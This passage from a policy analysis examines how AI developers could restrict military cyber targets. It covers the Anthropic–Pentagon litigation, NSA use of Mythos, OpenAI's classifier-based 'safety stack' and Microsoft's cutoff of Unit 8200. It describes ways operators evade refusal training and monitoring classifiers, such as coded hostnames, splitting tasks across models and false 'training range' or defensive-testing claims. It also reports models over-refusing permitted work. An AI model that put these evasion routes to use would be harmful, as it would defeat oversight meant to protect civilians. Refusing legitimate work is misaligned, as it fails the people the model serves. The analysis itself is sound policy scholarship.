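| Outcome | Lin set it aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 covers "covert acts or hacks", and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is doing neither. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the Pentagon controlled which new versions it installed.

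Lin also concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael wrote his memorandum only after Hegseth had announced the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The government also kept discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company, and the National Security Agency began to use it. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, accepted that the department could choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

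The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military AI purchases during a war.

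In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not avoid new versions by keeping an old one because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

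That reply is difficult to dismiss, because the declarations before Lin showed that Anthropic had no control over a deployed model but a great deal over the next one. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version first, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a deliberate change. How reassuring that is depends on how well the tests detect behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

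In explaining why the Pentagon did not need to try something milder, Katsas also accepted Hegseth's choice of a clean break over "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. The remark suggests that a restriction would be hard to audit, since the customer itself expected delay, expense and uncertainty in finding out how its own contractors were using the model, and an outsider would find this much harder.

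Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

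If her distinction is correct, a developer can safely tell a military customer that its model will refuse certain targets, and the customer can buy another model. Under the majority's reading, disclosing such a limit does not protect the developer, which may also lose its other defence business if it tries to build in a limit the government rejects. MeriTalk reported in April that the label prevents contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures together could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers.

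On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind.

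As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the second designation remains in force.

### Refusal training

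Refusal training is the one limit that could have worked on the Pentagon's networks without Anthropic observing how the model was used. The developer uses examples of requests the model should decline to adjust its parameters until it declines those and similar requests. The model keeps refusing them until the customer retrains or replaces it.

Anthropic does not seem to have relied on training for the two disputed limits, since Lin described the policy as purely contractual. Training would have suited them badly anyway. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers, and a model that ranks targets in a video cannot determine whether an officer will check the ranking. Surveillance is difficult because a request to match one name against phone records may be proper, but a program can send a million such requests separately.

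A restriction on cyber targets has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer trained a model to help break into military networks but not hospitals. The model would have to recognise a hospital from what it could read, such as domain names, file names or patient records. An agent exploring a network on its own would see many more such clues than a chatbot answering one question, so the training might well stop a careless operator.

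A determined operator could get around it, because the customer controls nearly everything the model reads. The operator could replace the names with numbers, or have one copy of the model write an exploit and another use it. The operator could also tell the model that the network was a training range. The GTG-1002 operators got past the public version of Claude with a similar claim, that they were doing defensive testing. A military unit would often be telling the truth about the range, so a model that always rejected this claim would be useless for exercises.

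The model can also refuse when it shouldn't. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nothing in the record suggests Anthropic intended this, and once it found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it.

On a classified network, Anthropic could not see when its model wrongly refused a request or wrongly helped with one. The Pentagon would have strong reason to report refusals that hindered its work, but little reason to report help that the model should have refused to give. Over time, Anthropic would hear mostly complaints that the model was too strict, and would probably loosen its training in response.

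The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about unwanted refusals. At the hearing in May, Katsas said "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. In its opinion, the majority again cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

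The concern is fair when a refusal depends on the model's guess about who owns a network. In the depot operation described earlier, an agent might enter the local internet provider, find the hospital's traffic and stop. The restriction would have protected the hospital, but the unit's tools might remain on the provider's equipment for defenders to find, with no agent to remove them. A developer could reduce the risk by training the model to object before the operation starts, when stopping is less disruptive, or to hand control to a human operator. Neither would help much if the model recognised the hospital only once it was inside.

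The Pentagon's tests make the model's refusals easier to predict, but they also let the customer reject a model that refuses too much. A developer could try to hide a refusal from the tests, but that would be very close to the sabotage both laws are meant to prevent, and it would prove Michael right. An honest developer can therefore keep only the refusals that the customer knows about and has accepted.

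Developers have some leverage because military customers want newer models and have to return to the developer to get them. If Katsas is right that the Pentagon can't stay with an old version, each new version gives the developer a chance to ask for a restriction. But the customer can also use that chance to ask for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "all lawful uses" while discussing a new deployment.

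Anthropic could also argue that Claude was not ready for autonomous warfare, which is a claim about its own product. That argument would be harder to make about cyber targets. A model that can break into a Russian depot can probably break into a Portuguese clinic just as reliably, so a developer that allowed the first and forbade the second would be disagreeing with the government about whom to attack. That is closer to a veto over operations than either of the limits Anthropic defended. The reliability argument would work better for a ban on attacking shared networks, because a model might not be able to predict which hospitals would lose service.

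## Claude Mythos at the National Security Agency

The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was removing Claude from its classified networks. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and newspapers report that the NSA is using it to look for ways into foreign networks. This is the closest public case to a developer licensing AI for offensive cyber operations, but almost everything known about the offensive work comes from unnamed sources.

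### What is reported and what is on the record

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access to only about 40 organisations, 12 of which it named, because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a wider release. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported that the NSA was using the model. The sources did not make clear what the NSA was using it for. Most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

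The claim about offensive use came from the *Financial Times* in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper cited "people familiar with the arrangement", who said about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and customise the model. China and Iran were given as examples of countries whose networks Mythos could help the agency enter. The sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* went further and described operations already aimed at both countries, but the article's text said only that the NSA could use the model against them.

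In a *New York Times* article of 16 August, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), officials said that the NSA may use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the US military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of adversaries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials described tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

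The article does not say whether the NSA was looking for weaknesses in foreign networks by studying copies of their software in a laboratory or by probing the networks themselves. Only probing involves interacting with someone else's computers. None of the coverage establishes that Mythos has taken part in a live intrusion.

The most prominent statement by a named official came in June, when Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, recounted a conversation with the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. According to Warner, Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that an unnamed official later disputed this to *The Economist*'s defence editor. The official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was red-teaming,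 in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. In both accounts, the networks that the NSA used Mythos to break into were American.

### How Anthropic's written position changed

In 2024 Anthropic's public position was that government agencies could not use Claude for this kind of work. When it made two Claude 3 models available to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic published contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. They applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier on the company's scale of risk. Every other restriction remained, including the ban on "malicious cyber operations".

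Anthropic did not define "malicious" in the announcement, so a government lawyer could argue that the ban on malicious operations doesn't cover properly authorised ones. But the agencies Anthropic was writing about would nearly always have legal authority for what they did, and it listed the ban beside others on weapons design and censorship. If legal authority were enough to lift the ban, Anthropic would have had little reason to include it.

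The California court found that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations. A month later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive publicly listed "cyber operations" among the ways the military and other national security agencies already used Claude. He did not say whether these operations were offensive or defensive. The only uses he ruled out were the two at issue in the Pentagon dispute.

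Neither document explains when or why the position changed. Pentagon officials told the *Times* that Anthropic had first given them 25 pages of restrictions, which shrank to those two over months of argument. If any of the 25 pages limited cyber targets, Anthropic had dropped that limit from those negotiations by February. But it may have agreed to separate terms with the NSA.

Amodei also responded to the accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto, writing that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A standing rule against hacking hospitals would be consistent with that statement because both sides would know about it in advance, whereas withdrawing the model because the company disliked one target would not.

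Meanwhile, the public rules on hacking became more detailed. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on cybersecurity and AI agents that took effect that September. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* forbids ordinary customers from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission. It also effectively restricts targets by network type, by banning unauthorised access to election, healthcare and financial systems and any help in disrupting power grids, water treatment or telecommunications.

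Under the policy, Anthropic may sign a contract with a government customer to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. An older version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the same clause, so the company could allow offensive work through a contract that nobody outside would read, without first rewriting its public rules.

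Such a contract would have to omit some of Anthropic's ordinary prohibitions, since an intelligence agency could hardly accept bans on unauthorised access or on interfering with military bases. But it might accept the ban on entering healthcare systems, at least with exceptions, and Anthropic could reuse its existing wording. Whether the company kept that ban for the NSA is not public.

### Whether any target limit applies

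No published document shows a limit on whose networks the NSA may attack with Mythos. The four countries in the *Times* article are the same four that Congress named in its 2018 law on military cyber operations. The match may only reflect that American intelligence agencies worry about these countries most, which is a simpler explanation than an adversary clause. A description of the NSA's work would probably include them whether or not a contract mentioned them.

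The contract clause in the public policy refers to the customer's mission and legal authorities, so it may loosely limit use to that mission. Because the NSA collects foreign signals intelligence, a contract with such a clause would presumably not cover, for example, stealing designs for an American company to sell. But like a "lawful use" term, this limit could loosen whenever the government gave the agency a new task.

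A limit would also be hard to apply because the NSA does both defensive and offensive work. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and patch vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems. Foreign networks may have the same vulnerabilities, so to allow the defensive work but restrict the offensive, Anthropic would need to know what the NSA did with each one it found.

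Several other facts that would decide the matter are secret. The public does not know whether the NSA's version of Mythos refuses anything the agency has asked it to do, or whether Anthropic has changed the model's training for the agency. Nor does it know who keeps the logs, what Anthropic may do if it finds a breach, or where the model runs. If the NSA runs it on its own classified systems, Anthropic is back in the position it described to the courts, with the important difference that some of its employees are in the building.

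### Engineers as observers

Embedded engineers could partly solve the problem Anthropic had on the Pentagon's networks, where it could not see any prompts. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes them as building custom applications and showing NSA officials how to use the technology. Both are hard to do without learning something about the NSA's work. An engineer who adapts a model to a task needs examples of the task, and one who fixes a fault usually needs to see the prompt that caused it.

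How much the engineers learn depends on what they do there, which the *Financial Times*' sources could not fully describe. An engineer who only builds a tool for finding flaws in routers would know the make of router and perhaps how the NSA tests its exploits, but a different team could choose the target and carry out the intrusion without her. An engineer who helped during the intrusion would see much more, possibly including the victim's name, but he would also be taking part in the operation he was supposed to check.

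Secrecy inside the agency further limits what Anthropic's engineers can see. People with a security clearance may see only the information at that level that they need for their job, and agencies put their most sensitive programmes in compartments that even cleared colleagues cannot enter. The agency decides what an Anthropic engineer needs to know. It could give the engineers invented addresses and test networks, which would be normal security practice but would also conceal any breach of the target restrictions. Even with full access, half a dozen people could not watch every user.

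An engineer who did see a forbidden target would have few people to tell. Disclosing classified information about communications intelligence to an unauthorised person is a federal crime, so she could tell a manager at Anthropic only if that manager had a clearance and access to the same programme. She could also go to an NSA supervisor or the agency's inspector general, and employees of intelligence contractors have a protected route to the congressional intelligence committees. Those channels exist mainly for reporting illegality, waste and abuse, so the officials who run them might give little attention to a lawful operation that broke a promise to a software supplier.

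Even a report that reached the right person at Anthropic would be hard to act on. The company could not tell its other employees, or perhaps its board, why it wanted to end the contract. If the NSA denied the breach, Anthropic would have to argue about evidence that it could not remove from the building where it was kept.

The engineers are also there to make the model useful. If Mythos stops at a network it classifies as a hospital's, the operator will probably ask the nearest engineer to fix the problem. That request may be the company's best chance to learn about a forbidden target, because it would show what the operator was trying to do. But the engineer is also under the most pressure to help at that point. The network may really be a military one with a misleading name, the operator may be in a hurry, and the engineer will have to work with the same people the next day.

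Employees in this position depend on the customer for their access and probably for their standing at work, since support engineers are usually judged by whether the customer is happy. Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles, and Pentagon officials held it against Anthropic that a question was even raised about the Maduro operation. An engineer at the NSA who began asking who owned each network might soon lose her access.

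Anthropic could reduce the conflict by assigning one group of cleared staff to support the NSA's users and another to check them. The second group would have a written right to read the audit logs and would report to a cleared executive. It would also need access to target information across programmes, which is the access an intelligence agency is least likely to give a private company. None of the published accounts mentions such an arrangement. They describe the six engineers only as helpers, and there is no public sign that anyone intended them to enforce anything.

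### Losing Mythos 5

In June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the newest version of Anthropic's model, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Defense One. One of them said that some analysts had learned of the loss on a Friday. The Trump administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic that month, citing national security, and the company had responded by withdrawing its two most advanced models from everyone, including American agencies. The loss therefore resulted from the administration's decision and the way Anthropic chose to comply, not from anyone attacking a forbidden target.

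The NSA may not have lost all access to Mythos. According to the official who spoke to *The Economist*'s editor, the agency's red teams had been authorised to use the model only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected security researchers and organisations. Another source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. If both were right, the NSA had access to Mythos under more than one set of terms. A target restriction would then have to appear in every agreement, because a team could otherwise do the forbidden work under one that lacked it.

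The published account leaves unclear whether Anthropic can cut off the NSA's access to Mythos 5. If Anthropic was hosting the model, disabling it would have cut the analysts off automatically. But the agency may have been running its own copy and, to comply with the order, told its staff to stop using it. In either case, the cut-off is a poor model for enforcing a target restriction, because the teams that reportedly lost access were testing American defences.

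Access began to return within weeks. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported on 27 June that the company was restoring the model to selected organisations. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by 1 July the Commerce Department had permitted both models to return to their respective users. Neither report establishes when the NSA's red teams got Mythos 5 back, though the agency was using some version of Mythos by the time of the *Times* article in August.

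Little seems to have become public about the NSA's use of Mythos since then. The appeals court's September ruling kept one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations in force, but the NSA already had an exemption from the ban. There is no public account of whether that exemption changed.

The exemption suggests that Anthropic had some bargaining power, at least for a time. A senior official who had recently left the government told the *Times* that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". A supplier needed this badly could ask for a target restriction in return. But the rest of the Pentagon was already changing suppliers quickly. By August, officials said that nearly all the military systems that had used Claude had moved to other companies' models, and that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.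 By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest test network without help, so the NSA had a plausible alternative to Mythos as well.

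## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon: limits in a cloud the developer runs

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI runs the models itself under this agreement, so it should be able to block requests as they arrive, which Anthropic could not do. This makes the arrangement better suited to a target restriction, but OpenAI has published nothing that limits whose networks the military may attack.

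### What OpenAI published

OpenAI described the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company listed three red lines: its technology must not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

OpenAI said it would protect these limits partly by technical means. The models run only in the cloud and never on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. Requests pass through a "safety stack", which includes classifiers that OpenAI can update and over which it keeps "full discretion". Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

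The published contract language is more permissive than the red lines suggest. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

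None of this mentions cyber targets. The surveillance amendment comes closest, because it restricts targets by nationality and would presumably cover breaking into an American's email account to monitor its owner. The contract also bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval, which might include launching a cyber operation. But that clause determines who chooses the target and doesn't rule any target out.

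OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the contract didn't cover intelligence work under Title 50. These terms limit who can use the service without restricting its targets. They also don't exclude Cyber Command, the military's main hacking force, because it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. At the time of the announcement, Cyber Command had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, though training staff to use a chatbot is far from hacking.

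The exclusion may not last either. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Mulligan wrote that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place". Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the contract contained the exclusion.

### What a classifier would see

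The parties could add the narrow clause suggested earlier, which would bar the customer from using the model to impair a hospital or a civilian electricity supplier. How far OpenAI's classifiers could enforce it would depend on how the cyber unit works.

In the depot operation, the unit begins by studying a router. The classifier would receive code, questions about the code and eventually an exploit, but no target, because the unit hasn't given the model one. The unit could then copy the exploit to another system and use it there, and OpenAI's servers would have no record of that use.

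The classifier would receive much more information if the unit used the model as an agent inside the depot's network. An agent sends a command, reads the result and chooses its next command, and each exchange passes through the model. The results would often contain internet addresses, machine names and file names. OpenAI could check the addresses against a list of hospital networks and update the list without training a new model.

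The customer could make that check useless by replacing names with codes. Even in a cloud-only deployment, the tools that carry out the agent's commands may run on the customer's systems. Software there could replace every address with a label such as "Host 14" before the results reached OpenAI. An intelligence or military unit might do this for ordinary security reasons, not to hide a breach.

Replacing names with codes would not hide everything, because the agent has to read enough of the network to work on it. A database with columns for wards and blood groups probably belongs to a hospital, whatever label the machine has. But the hospital could be military, or the database could belong to an insurer or a training range built to look like a hospital. An adversary clause would be harder to apply, since shipping records in Russian could come from an army depot or a haulage firm in Kazakhstan.

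When targets have coded names, a provider running the model can enforce a mission clause, which limits what the model does to a network, better than a limit on whose network it is, though imperfectly. A command to erase a disk or stop a service looks destructive even if the machine is called "Host 14", so a classifier could block it without knowing who owned the machine. The classifier would make some mistakes, because operators also delete files to cover their tracks and agents stop programs for harmless reasons. The unit could also get around the classifier by having a human type the final command.

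When forbidden requests are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cyber unit sends 100,000 requests a month, ten of which concern a hospital's network. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce about 1,009 flags, nine of them correct. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a month. If the flagged requests were reviewed instead, someone would have to read about 50 classified requests every working day.

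### Who reads a flagged request

OpenAI could not send a flagged request to its ordinary safety team, because the request might contain the name of a secret target. Anyone reading it would need a security clearance and a reason to know about the operation. OpenAI's published text doesn't establish whether its cleared staff may read requests, whether they receive the flags, or whom they may tell.

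The answer may be in the "System Oversight" section of a contract document dated 27 February. The government released the document after a lawsuit but blacked out the entire section, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this may not be significant because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

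The same document allows OpenAI's engineers to work at "combatant commands", which include Cyber Command. An engineer there might learn what "Host 14" was, though she would face the same pressures as Anthropic's engineers at the NSA. She would have an advantage over them because OpenAI runs the classifiers, so a suspicious request might reach her even if nobody in the unit showed it to her.

If a classifier blocked a command aimed at a computer that appeared to belong to a hospital, the operator would probably complain. A cleared OpenAI employee might then read the request and ask the operator's unit about it. The unit could reply that the computer belonged to a military command post, or that the target was classified beyond her access. She could refer the matter to a cleared executive, who would have to decide whether to keep blocking an operation that the Pentagon considered lawful.

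OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," as Tillipman reports. He also told them that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. An automatic block might stop an operation for a few hours, but OpenAI's management therefore seems unlikely to keep it in place against a direct instruction from the Pentagon.

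### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Critics argue that the agreement's wording lets the government set the limits. The anonymous guest post *All Lawful Use*, on Astral Codex Ten, points out that the main rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to those rules would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this, because it cites the weapons directive by its 2023 date but gives no date for the surveillance laws or the general permission for lawful use.

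The critics' argument is stronger for foreign cyber targets. Domestic surveillance is at least subject to the Fourth Amendment and a special court, even if the critics are right about the loopholes. But according to the guest post, the government may lawfully spy on foreigners abroad, individually or in bulk. A promise to follow American law therefore gives very little protection to someone like the owner of a mail server in Lisbon.

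The surveillance amendment also shows how a cyber clause could fail. Carson, imagining himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer, argued that searching commercially purchased data might not count as "surveillance", because intelligence agencies use a narrower legal definition (reproduced in thezvi, *A Tale of Three Contracts*). A ban on "attacking" hospitals would have a similar gap, since the Pentagon's cyber manual treats copying their records as exploitation rather than attack. Tillipman worries that the word "intentionally" may excuse surveillance that is a by-product of some other task. If a cyber clause contained that word, the unit could shut down the depot's internet provider and say it never meant to cut off the hospital.

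OpenAI mainly answers that the technical layers matter more than the wording. It argued that its red lines were "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements because it controlled the deployment, whereas other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. The blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had classifiers and engineers too. But Anthropic's monitor on the Pentagon's networks could not block anything, so OpenAI seems to have been right that the two deployments differed.

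Tillipman also thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could prevent a use instead of giving OpenAI grounds to complain afterwards. But nobody outside the deal knows which term prevails if the stack blocks a lawful request. OpenAI could point to its "full discretion", or to the contract's reference to safety protocols. The Pentagon could point to "all lawful purposes". In the January memorandum that set the policy behind that phrase, Hegseth also tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

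The negotiations provide a little evidence that OpenAI can resist the Pentagon's requests. A version of the contract that the government released included a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told Biddle that this version was a draft, and that it had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew this hours later. The government has redacted the matching passage in the 27 February version, so outsiders can't check whether the language was removed.

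OpenAI can now change what a deployed system will do in the middle of an operation, a power the Pentagon wrongly suspected Anthropic of having. Using that power could be risky, because in September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's second designation based on what the company did, not its motives. The Pentagon might argue that adding a classifier that stopped a lawful operation was "manipulating" the product in the same sense. OpenAI would have a much better defence if the contract expressly allowed it to block attacks on hospitals, so the wording and the technical layers of a cyber restriction depend on each other.

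### Other developers' terms

Google accepted weaker terms in April. Its contract reportedly says that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to The Information, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If the Pentagon can have a classifier adjusted on request, the classifier can't enforce a restriction the Pentagon wants to break.

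On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All the agreements allow "lawful operational use". In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had not received the terms. She asked whether all eight companies had signed the same language, and whether OpenAI's agreement still used the language the company had published in February.

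A restriction that only one supplier enforces is weaker when others are available. If OpenAI's classifier blocked the unit at the hospital's provider, the unit could give the task to another company's model. It could also divide the work from the start, using one model to find the flaw and another to carry out the intrusion, so that neither developer saw the whole operation. Altman told employees that at least one rival, probably xAI, would in effect promise the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

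The government has considered making refusals a breach in civilian contracts as well. MeriTalk reported that under a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. With such a clause, a vendor could not rely on its own usage policy to restrict targets, so the government would have to accept the restriction as a contract term.

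### What the contract is worth against a government

American procurement law allows a vendor to restrict how the government uses its product. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that vendors do so all the time. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, it starts from the vendor's standard terms, including the acceptable use policy. Under an "other transaction", the parties can agree to almost any restriction.

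OpenAI's original 2025 award was an "other transaction", according to the procurement database HigherGov, and the February document appears to amend it. So the law would not prevent OpenAI from adding a cyber target restriction, but the Pentagon would have to agree.

If the Pentagon then broke the restriction, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract. Tillipman notes that it could do so even where the contract only repeats the law, although it generally couldn't sue over a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could sue if the Pentagon breached the contract by attacking a foreign hospital. However, the usual remedy is money, and OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had lost any. The hospital would have suffered the harm, and it isn't a party to the contract.

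Stopping work is risky too, because it breaches the usual duty to keep performing during a dispute and damages the performance record that agencies consult when they award new contracts, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. An other transaction agreement could give OpenAI better remedies, such as the right to suspend a single unit's access immediately, preserve the logs and take the dispute to a cleared arbitrator. OpenAI's published terms mention only termination, and Tillipman points out that undisclosed provisions may require OpenAI to give the government notice and time to correct the breach first.

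A vendor can also wait for the contract to end, as Google did with Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel its work. Management refused, but later decided not to seek a follow-on contract, and Trope notes that Google went on to win other defence and intelligence work. This precedent is encouraging for a developer that wants to leave quietly, but leaving gave Google no control over how the Pentagon used what it had already built.

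Secrecy would make a breach claim harder to prove. OpenAI's best evidence would be classified logs, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep them out of court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents a court from deciding a contractor's defence, the court should generally leave the parties where they were. OpenAI could therefore be left without a ruling on whether the government breached the agreement, even after a forbidden operation had taken place.

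The government could also try to prevent OpenAI from leaving. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Commerce Department rules under the Act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, but a target restriction negotiated for a single customer would be harder to describe as regular.

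It is unclear whether the government could use the Act to make a developer switch off a classifier. The question matters more when the developer runs the deployment, because the government has no copy of the model to keep using. It would need OpenAI's staff to keep the service running and remove the block, which gives the company some bargaining power even if it would probably lose in court.

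## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a supplier cuts off a military customer

OpenAI has reserved the right to stop serving a military customer, and Microsoft has already used a similar right. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled cloud storage and AI services it provided to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Newspapers had reported that the unit used them to store and analyse intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

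The rule at issue banned mass surveillance of civilians, not hacking. But the press identified the customer as Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence for the Israeli army and also works in cyber warfare. Such a unit might well want a model for offensive cyber operations. Microsoft also hosted the services itself, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon.

### A review that found nothing

Early public evidence came from Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation published that February. The reporters had seen internal Microsoft data, which showed that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers. The data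 also showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to process calls and messages collected through mass surveillance.

Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) noted that the company did not name the firm or release its report.

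The review may have fallen short partly because of what it was looking for. Microsoft's statement dealt mainly with harm to people in Gaza. On surveillance, Microsoft said that militaries typically use their own software or buy it from defence companies, and that it had not supplied the ministry with any such software. That may well have been true, but a unit with its own surveillance software still needs somewhere to store the recordings.

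Microsoft also conceded in the statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

### What the journalists added

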